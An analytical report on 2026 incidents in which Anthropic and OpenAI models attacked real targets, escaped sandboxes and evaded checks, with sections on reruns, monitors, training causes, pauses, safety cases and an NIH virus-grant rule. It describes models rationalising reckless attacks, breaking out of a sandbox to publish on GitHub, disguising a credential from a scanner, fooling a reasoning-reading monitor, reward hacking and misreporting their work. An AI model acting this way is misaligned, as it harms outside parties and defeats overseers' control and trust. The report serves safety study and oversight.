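| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the network was real | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
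| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | None continued by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated alternative |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the permitted targets just before the action | 90% stopped |
| Mythos 5 | Added the same reminder three turns earlier | 40% stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a business record showing that the target was real | 67% engaged the target, compared with 69% without the edit |
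| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | 23% engaged it, nearly all only to read |
| Internal research model | None (rerun from the point where it had originally stopped) | 5.5% backed off within ten actions |
| Internal research model | Added a statement to its own reasoning that the target was real | All backed off |

These results distinguish between causes that could not be told apart from the transcripts alone. Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission but barely to evidence about whether the target was real. Mythos 5 registered signs that the target was real but continued anyway, unless the evidence was unambiguous. The reminder's effect faded within three turns, which suggests what Anthropic calls a momentum effect, in which a model's own recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction. This is a concern for developers who rely on a warning at the start of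 a 30-hour run.

Later work on the AISI incident supports the idea of momentum. Infobae reports that on 23 October Anthropic published reruns in which a warning about real people, added to the model's notes before the attack began, cut the share of attacks from 83 to 13 per cent. Once an attack was under way, Mythos 5 gave it up in only 2 per cent of reruns, or 5 per cent with explicit evidence that the developers were real. AISI found that the model kept attempting attacks even after being told repeatedly that the targets were real people outside the test, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. So the finding that plain evidence stops Mythos 5 holds only for one point in one transcript.

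The 5.5 per cent figure for the internal research model is also hard to interpret. If every stretch of ten actions gave the model a fresh and independent 5.5 per cent chance of backing off, the chance that it would do so within 120 actions would be

1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 49 per cent

But if the same thing kept it going in each stretch, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

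Resampling has other limits. A rerun begins with a long record of the model's earlier misconduct, which may encourage more. In the longer reruns, another Claude model made up the tool results, and AI graders classified most of the behaviour. Anthropic therefore relies more on differences between edited and unedited versions than on any single percentage.

### Inspecting activations and rebuilding the scenario

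Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic used a tool called a natural language autoencoder to turn them into short written descriptions. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these the description indicated that the environment was real. A second tool, which compares activations with those that usually precede a given word, found slightly more signs of doubt in such passages than in matched ones (11.6 per cent of positions against 8.2 per cent).

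These results are consistent with a model that had doubts it never wrote down, but the first tool's output is sometimes made up, and Anthropic gives no baseline for how often the tool would signal "real" during a simulated test. Its output also described some of the model's answers as building a justification for continuing, which might just be an accurate summary of what the answers said. Anthropic calls the evidence weak, and it would not support a conclusion on its own.

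In the last method, the researchers rebuilt the situation from scratch as a simulated hacking test whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. They recorded how often each model took a severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or publishing malicious code. Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

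A second set of simulations, covering ordinary software work, measured how often models tried to get out of a sandbox. Mythos 5 tried in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic's chart shows the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 trying in 70 per cent, although Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models in every replication.

Rebuilding lets developers test many models over many runs, so the results don't depend on a single transcript. But the rebuilt internet is fake, and in the hacking simulation, every harmful run involved a model that had correctly decided that at least part of its surroundings was not real. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably made it more frequent. The simulation is therefore better evidence for ranking Mythos 5 below its successors than for predicting how the successors would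 behave on the real internet.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they realise that someone is testing them. In replays of the original transcripts, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time at the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, but it almost always went ahead at the key point in the internal research model's transcript.

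### How the July conclusion changed

In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said its models had treated real systems as targets because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models, the internal research model, had stopped on its own.

Neither point held up under closer study. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had said. It now attributes their behaviour to *biased reasoning*, which means reading evidence selectively in favour of carrying on, and *recklessness*, which means being ready to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. The reruns suggest that the developers of the model that stopped were lucky it did.

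In its revised explanation, Anthropic does not go as far as saying that the models lied. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of being dishonest in its reasoning, though some of the model's answers contradicted one another and so cannot all have been sincere. The open connection was also a real operational failure, since none of this would have happened with it closed. But while the July explanation implied that fixing the network would be enough, the September one means that the models themselves need correcting, and that any other test with an impossible task and an unclear boundary could produce the same behaviour.

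### The monitor that accepted the model's explanation

Anthropic also replayed the first three incidents through its monitors. One monitor, an AI model that reviews transcripts after the event and looks mainly for sabotage, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, so the monitor treated the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

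Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not be enough to fix this. The monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because the model's reasoning identified the harm, and the monitor flagged nothing without that reasoning. Running two reviews, one with the chain of thought and one without, would have caught both cases.

Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports a similar warning from AISI that mistaken reasoning can make harmful actions look harmless to anyone relying on it. The monitoring that OpenAI strengthened after July also reads agents' reasoning, so a model's mistaken reasoning may mislead the monitor too, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

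Other safeguards did better, but some would be impractical in this setting. The classifiers on Anthropic's public models would have blocked all three incidents, mostly because they block any offensive hacking exercise, including a legitimate test. A filter used in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the internal research model's, whose run looked much like a normal exercise. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch all these behaviours, but it built them after the incidents, and detecting a new kind of incident will be a harder test.

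### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found milder forms of it, but no single root cause. In about 2 to 3 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes, models recognised a rule and then argued their way around it. More rarely, Mythos 5 justified a reckless act on the grounds that a website was only a mock-up, which was true in training. Some of the tasks involved were faulty and had no legitimate solution.

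The rates of biased reasoning did not rise during training, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that its training did not directly reward such reasoning. That inference is plausible but indirect, and comparing the scores of episodes with and without biased reasoning would be a better test. The tendency is also too common to explain Mythos 5's actions by itself, since several older models scored worse than Mythos 5 in simulations built to provoke biased reasoning.

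The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and continued training it on a wider set of *alignment environments*, exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task legitimately. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

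Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 on early exercises of this kind. It released another version without them because employees found that one more usable and its slightly worse alignment scores were within normal variation. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake. Their removal probably contributed to the model's behaviour, but the released version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions.

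A separate experiment supports a link with reward hacking. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that models could cheat in. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a model trained this way attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the production models attacked. Rewarding cheating can therefore produce such behaviour, though the experiment does not establish that it did so in Mythos 5.

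### The rollback, the freeze and the pause

Anthropic had already interrupted training twice that year because of reward hacking. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic changed the environments that had taught this behaviour, since the model would probably have learned it again otherwise, and resumed training from a checkpoint that predated it. Only three days of training were lost, because the behaviour produced distinctive text and staff caught it early. Anthropic had no comparable signal for Mythos 5 because it had not been closely tracking biased reasoning before the incidents.

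By spring, teams were producing new training environments faster than anyone could check them. Some runs had also accidentally trained on models' chains of thought, which may teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. A flagged environment could return only after its owners fixed it and it passed a new review.

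Anthropic admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use despite the freeze. The automated part of the system had worked, as it had at OpenAI on 27 June.

In the third interruption, after the July discoveries, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It used the time to build a classifier that detects attempts to probe or leave a sandbox. If being caught lowers a model's score, training may favour escape attempts that the classifier doesn't recognise. Anthropic says it modified the classifier to avoid this. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for an updated classifier.

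Anthropic's own cyber evaluations restarted with a live monitor that blocks an escape attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The riskiest ones also moved to stronger sandboxes. For outside testers, Anthropic asked for commitments before work on unreleased models could resume:

- Keep the sandbox off the internet by default and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision, and fix what it finds.
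- Confirm that the task can be solved.
- State the permitted targets and actions in the prompt.
- Monitor each run live and end it if the model goes beyond them.

The list is based closely on what went wrong. One item is to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"), since a false claim had given the models a reason to treat the real internet as fake. Checking that a task is solvable matters because three of the four models had lost or failed to break into their intended target before they went elsewhere. When a rerun gave the internal research model a working way to give up, it always did so within four turns of losing its target.

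Anthropic later tightened the restrictions. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes a November post in which the company said it had temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access. Tests of web search, which need a connection, now run under live monitoring.

### METR's review

Apart from AISI's study of its own incident, almost everything known about these events comes from Anthropic. By September it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. In July, Anthropic also said it was discussing access to the models themselves.

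That last item would make the inquiry stronger than the one at OpenAI, whose investigators could not run the main model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had asked for it in its July proposal, along with access to training data. If METR had both, it could repeat Anthropic's reruns using its own edits and graders, and check whether the training records support the claim that no single cause stands out.

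METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended on 4 November, so METR may be using the extension or still writing. Two other METR publications could be mistaken for these findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses a different document using only its text. Anthropic had the right to veto that review, though it redacted nothing. METR's report of 5 November covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the incident investigation.

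Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check the company's interpretation of the model's reasoning. Readers still have only Anthropic's account of the resampling rates, the activation results and the training records.

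## Three restart decisions at OpenAI: limited access restored, training resumed, a release cancelled

Several times in 2026, OpenAI stopped using or training some of its models and later decided what could run again. It restored limited access to a long-running model after repairing it, resumed training after pauses in the summer and in September, and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra while keeping the base model for later training. The long-running model is the closest match to a component that does better than expected, because it found an improved way to train another model and got out of a sandbox that had held earlier models. The other decisions were mainly about security and behaviour, but OpenAI explained at least some of its conditions for going ahead.

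### A model that published its own discovery

OpenAI designed the long-running model to work alone on hard problems for very long periods. Around May, the company announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometric claim about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. Staff then used the model under limits and monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong.

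One evaluation used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which entrants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Each step adjusts the model's weights once, and the *learning rate* sets how large the adjustment is. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of training. The model being evaluated developed a schedule for lowering it, called PowerCool, that led to a significant improvement.

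OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which were to submit results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked the connection, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then made the submission. The conflicting instructions explain why the model tried GitHub, but it should have stopped when the connection was blocked.

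### An output that nobody could recall

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later world records, ranging from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 set one of them while the company Prime Intellect was testing it on the speedrun. Opus read the submission, used the discoveries and credited them.

Pausing OpenAI's model did nothing to stop this. Halting a component prevents it from producing more results, and locking its weights prevents new copies from running, but neither affects results that other people have already read.

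The leak seems to have been harmless, and it was informative because outsiders built record entries on the method. Those entries are better evidence that the gain was real than anything OpenAI could have published alone. They may contain other improvements, so they don't measure how much PowerCool contributed. But a model could post private data or attack code by the same route, and closing the submission soon afterwards would then do little good.

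Developers therefore have to control outputs before they leave the company. The Slack instruction would have let staff decide what to publish, but it relied on the model obeying, and the network behind it was not fully closed. A company with good records can undo some of the effects of outputs used internally, but nobody tracks how outputs are used outside it. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI proposed in September that developers should be able to find every later use of a misaligned model's output, such as data it generated or answers it graded, and remove the effects.

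### The four repairs

OpenAI paused internal access to the model after this and similar incidents. In one, the model disguised a login credential so that a scanner would not recognise it, and told the user it was doing so. A control that approves or blocks single actions is easy to defeat this way, because each step may be acceptable on its own.

OpenAI first turned the observed failures into new tests to measure whether later changes helped. It then trained the model further to remember instructions in long sessions, because it had been worse at remembering them there. This training kept the model's behaviour within bounds for longer.

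The third repair was a monitor that reviews the whole session for signs that the model is getting around a limit. It can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI also gave users a better view of what the model had done and more control over it. The user decides whether a paused session continues. This is convenient when the alarm is false, but the user wants the task finished and so may be a poor judge of whether to take the risk. On 27 June, OpenAI staff in much the same position had misjudged a genuine alert.

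### What the replay test could show

To decide whether to restore access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited internal access. By 20 July, several weeks after it began restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention.

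The model does not always repeat its behaviour in a replay, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote, partly because of randomness and partly because staff cannot reconstruct the situation perfectly. This affects how to count the results. Imagine 40 replayed sessions in which the model misbehaves 25 times and the safeguards catch 22 of those. The catch rate is

22 ÷ 25 = 88 per cent

The other 15 sessions give no information about the monitor, and counting them as successes would wrongly raise the figure to 37 ÷ 40, or 92.5 per cent. The sample is also too small to rule out serious misses. If there were no serious misses among the 25, the true rate could still be about 3 ÷ 25, or 12 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent upper limit for an event that has not been observed. OpenAI did not publish its own counts.

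The test also has the same weakness as OpenAI's later replay of the July incident, because OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to the failures it replayed. A stronger test would replay only incidents set aside before the repairs began. OpenAI does report that improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which is some evidence that the repairs generalise.

At least one of the severity ratings looks too low. When its commands hung, the model tried to end every process it was allowed to end on that machine, and failed only because this command timed out. The damage would probably have been confined to one machine, but a rating should reflect what the model attempted, since the next attempt may work.

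OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day its responders linked its test agents to the breach of Hugging Face. One group had learned from its own pause and added monitoring to internal use of the long-running model, but the hacking test, a riskier activity elsewhere in the company, had no similar automated monitoring.

### Learning through limited use

OpenAI draws the opposite lesson from the episode, arguing that because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, a developer should give a few people access, watch closely, pause when something goes wrong and build better tests from the failures. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed the long-running model's behaviour, which supports this argument. Waiting for a perfect test would also leave developers guessing how people will use a model.

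The case against begins with the fact that limited use finds a failure by letting it happen. Consider a failure that occurs once in every 1,000 sessions. The chance of seeing it at least once in 300 sessions is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26 per cent

Staff would need to run about 3,000 sessions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once, and should expect three failures if they did not stop after the first. Letting the failure happen is acceptable when the aim is to learn whether a model posts results in the wrong place, but not whether it releases stolen data, because the developer cannot undo even the first release.

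"Limited" also described how many people used the model, while the sandbox was supposed to limit what the model could reach. Once the sandbox failed, a small trial could affect anyone on GitHub. The method works only if somebody notices the failure, and one of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about seven months.

The NanoGPT episode is weaker support for limited use than it first appears, because it happened during an evaluation. Staff could have learned the same thing from an evaluation with a fake GitHub inside a properly closed network. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes tests of a later model, includes a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment with internal coding traffic. Simulation exposes nobody outside the company to the model's actions, though a model may behave differently if it detects the simulation.

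Limited use therefore makes most sense after such simulations, and for models whose worst likely mistake can be undone. OpenAI moved some way towards this with Astra, when it introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal use.

### The August pause

The summer pause had two causes. The first was the July breach, after which OpenAI locked away the weights of the model family most involved. On 20 July it also shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI soon let models run code again under tighter restrictions, then considered each workload separately.

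The second cause was a set of test results from early August, when OpenAI's evaluations of Astra, then an upcoming model, showed large advances in coding and hacking. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. The test results were enough to prompt this pause, since Astra had played no part in the July breach.

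On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in RL on the latest models meant for release. The pause had already ended, but OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold. OpenAI later stressed that it had not halted all research.

The conditions for restarting ordinary workloads were fairly concrete. Code written by a model had to run in a stronger sandbox. Network controls had to prevent any single compromised workload or service from opening a route to the internet. Monitoring had to cover all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring would use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the workloads it covered. Engineers can check these requirements one workload at a time. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the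 new environments first, and a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting on 18 August.

The condition for restarting the largest run was vaguer. OpenAI wanted to use smaller training runs and evaluations to assess the model's behaviour, validate the safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment". Its August announcement didn't specify what score or rate would be enough. The company restarted the run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. An outsider cannot tell from the August announcement whether OpenAI gathered the evidence it wanted in the ten days before the restart or settled for less.

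The held run was probably for a later model than Astra, which OpenAI had been testing since early August and released on 3 September, six days after the restart. Some press coverage confused the two, including The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, which described Astra as the model that would result from the run.

Small runs are a sensible place to start, but they may understate the risk of a large one. In the model family behind most of the July activity, serious unauthorised communication had become more common as training went on. Suppose runs using 1, 2 and 4 units of computing power produce 1, 2 and 4 escape attempts per 10,000 episodes. If this linear trend continues, a run of 32 units will produce about 32 attempts per 10,000, but the developer cannot tell from the small runs whether it will continue. Restarting in stages can reduce the uncertainty.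 The forecast at 8 units is 8 attempts per 10,000, and if 20 occur, a stop rule should end the run before it gets any larger.

Reactions to the August pause were mostly favourable. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who argued that a pause should last "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than a fixed period. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom thought the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Both points suggest that a lab should publish its standard beforehand, so that it cannot quietly lower the standard when competitors release models.

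### The September pause and the October restart

OpenAI stopped training again after 20 September, when the research model described earlier reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network controls. This broader pause covered training, evaluation and tool use by the company's most capable models, and lasted 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use on 1 October and announced this on 23 October.

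The evidence for this restart came from teams of AI agents that OpenAI set to break out of its research environments. The agents found services that OpenAI had misconfigured and previously unknown flaws in open-source software, which they could use to reach the live internet and communicate across barriers meant to separate them. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

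OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company concluded that its agents had found no easy way to get online while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out a harder route, or an easy one that the monitors would see. Detecting the problem was not enough in September, because the automatic stop failed.

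A count of repaired flaws does not indicate how many remain. Two teams searching separately would give a rough estimate. If one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the teams know of 16 flaws, so about four are left to find. The formula assumes that the searches are independent, but agents running on the same model will tend to find the same flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of how many remain too low. At least one team should therefore use another developer's model, or people from outside.

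On 22 October, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported several vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI has since made this kind of attack continuous. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI describes teams of its strongest models trying to escape or to contact agents they should not be able to reach. Continuous testing is a better basis for continued training than a single test before a restart, because each new checkpoint may find a hole that the last one could not.

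### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, but announced on 28 September that it would not. The model was not one of those in the September pause. According to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, internal tests found that it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at telling users truthfully what it had and had not done. It was also worse at asking permission before continuing with tasks, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

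Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. The improvement may be connected to one of the faults, because a model that learns to push through obstacles may treat limits on its permission the same way. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that this balance remains difficult. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

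OpenAI cancelled the release but kept the base model, the version that exists before RL. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to look for the root cause and then use RL to reward the right behaviour. Keeping the base model avoids repeating the most expensive part of the work, and it is sound if the faults arose during RL. If they came from the base model, they may return in every model built on it. Retraining before the cause is known could also remove the visible signs of the faults but leave the underlying tendency.

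Comparing a model with its predecessor is a practical way to set a bar, but it works only if the predecessor was good enough. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AISI, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised that an action was out of bounds and went ahead anyway. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have realised that the exercise was a simulation. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning to the model's system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability.

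OpenAI did release the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. GPT-6.1 Astra failed partly because of how it reported its work, while GPT-6.2 Astra passed despite a decline in the same area. Omitting an obstacle may be less serious than misreporting an action, and OpenAI may have had good reason to treat the two models differently. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI lowered its standard for the new model.

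### A safety case before training continues

A *safety case* is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use such arguments to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. On 29 September 2026, the day after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed that developers write a safety case before frontier RL training.

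The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for alignment training, containment and monitoring. They do not cover employees' or customers' use of the model after training. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Several senior managers, including the chief scientist, would review each case, and any of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the training would answer for the case in their performance reviews. By 18 November, OpenAI counted safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

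This example uses made-up figures to show how the argument works. The claim is that a run of one million episodes may continue because an unnoticed escape is very unlikely.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely tries to leave its sandbox | 2 attempts in 2,000 test episodes | 0.1% |
| The sandbox stops most attempts | 1 of 50 attacks got out | 2% |
| Monitoring stops most escapes in time | 1 of 20 staged escapes got past it | 5% |

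The expected number of escapes that nobody stops is

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1

The chance of at least one is then about 63 per cent. A developer would presumably want that chance to be nearer 1 per cent, so the case fails even though each failure rate looks respectable alone. Getting to 1 per cent would take roughly a hundredfold improvement, such as a tenth as many attempts and a sandbox that fails a tenth as often. Writing the case down is useful mainly because someone then has to do this multiplication before the run starts.

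Even a case with better numbers could be wrong, because the samples are small. Two attempts in 2,000 episodes are compatible with a true rate of 0.3 per cent, and one success in 50 is compatible with a true rate of 9 per cent. Those two higher rates alone would raise the expected number of unstopped escapes from 1 to about 13.

The layers may also fail together. The calculation assumes that monitoring works equally well on every escape, but a model clever enough to escape may also be able to evade monitoring. If monitoring misses half of the 20 expected escapes, there will be 10 undetected escapes instead of 1. The July agents could also communicate, so once one of them found a way out, it could tell the others, and a million episodes would not be a million independent trials.

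The evidence on the first line is probably the weakest, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in training. OpenAI's guidelines therefore call for developers to track test recognition and set levels at which a run must not proceed. They also call for hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders and storing transcripts where nobody can alter them.

RL also keeps changing the model after the case is written, so a case based on Monday's checkpoint may not describe Friday's. The guidelines call for using checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack the sandbox, which helps if the attacks are frequent enough. A developer could also have the case lapse as soon as a checkpoint scores far above its forecast, since the evidence then concerns a weaker model, and pause the run until staff have repeated the tests. thezvi doubted that the guidelines as a whole would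 be enough but thought that full adoption would put developers "miles ahead" of their present position.

### Evidence, authority and outside checks

| Decision | Evidence OpenAI described | Who decided | Check by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore limited access to the long-running model | Replays of known failures, with only minor misses | OpenAI | Others reused its training method but did not test the safeguards |
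| Resume RL in August, then the largest run | New security and monitoring, smaller training runs | OpenAI | No published check of the restart evidence |
| Resume training on 1 October | Attacks by its own agents, followed by repairs | OpenAI | METR and Redwood found flaws but had not verified the repairs |
| Cancel GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results than its predecessor on honesty and scope | OpenAI | None reported |

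The evidence improved over these months. Replaying known failures can only confirm that old repairs work, whereas the agents that attacked the sandboxes in September were looking for new holes. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra needed less evidence than any of the restarts, because one clear failure is enough to withhold a model, while no number of passed tests proves that it is safe. Cancelling was also easier commercially, since GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and OpenAI kept the base model. According to thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cancellation in the "normal course" category on television.

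OpenAI's staff and leaders made all these decisions. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. The proposed vetoes would let more people stop a run, but they would all still work for a company that loses money and time when training stops. There was also some doubt about who assesses the risks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which the company denied.

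Outside evaluators have mostly tested finished models. AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, evaluated GPT-6 Astra's alignment, and OpenAI included both evaluations in the system card. An equivalent check on a restart would let an outside team choose the replays, attack the repaired sandbox with its own models and see the safety case before training resumes. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants a court to bar OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.

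OpenAI has called for common rules on other grounds. In a proposal reported on 1 December, it said that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It wants every developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass an agreed capability limit. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. Outsiders also cannot verify the capability figures OpenAI has published so far, because they come from its internal code.

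## Pathogen research: a grant that required work to stop if a modified virus outgrew its parent strain

OpenAI's proposed capability limit would need someone to measure each model and someone to act on the result. A US grant for virus research had trouble with both. From July 2016 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, required EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to stop work on any modified coronavirus that grew more than ten times as well as its parent strain. In October 2021 NIH announced that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result right away. EcoHealth was still disputing this in 2023.

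This case is closer than any of the AI cases to a part outperforming its parent, because NIH wrote the rule for a modified virus that outgrew its parent strain. In a letter to Congress on 20 October 2021, NIH (2021) called the result unexpected, "as opposed to something that the researchers set out to do".

Most public argument about the grant has instead been about whether the research caused the COVID-19 pandemic. NIH says the viruses studied were too genetically distant from SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, to have become it. Democratic staff on the House Oversight Committee also found no evidence that the funded work created the virus.

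### A limit that the grantee proposed

The most detailed history of the rule is *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (January 2023), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH. In May 2014, NIAID, NIH's institute for infectious diseases, awarded EcoHealth the grant to study how bat coronaviruses emerge. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which carried out the experiments at issue. In October 2014, the White House paused new funding for some *gain-of-function* research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

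In May 2016 NIAID told EcoHealth that its project might fall under the pause. EcoHealth replied that its modified viruses were highly unlikely to cause disease, and offered to stop working with any that grew faster than a set benchmark or grew more efficiently in human airway cells. It would then tell NIAID and help decide what to do next. On 7 July NIAID ruled that the pause did not apply and adopted a growth limit. In 2018 it decided that a newer review procedure for dangerous pathogens did not apply either, and again attached a growth limit.

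Both decisions rested on a forecast that the viruses would not become more dangerous. The limit was there in case the forecast was wrong.

### What the rule consisted of

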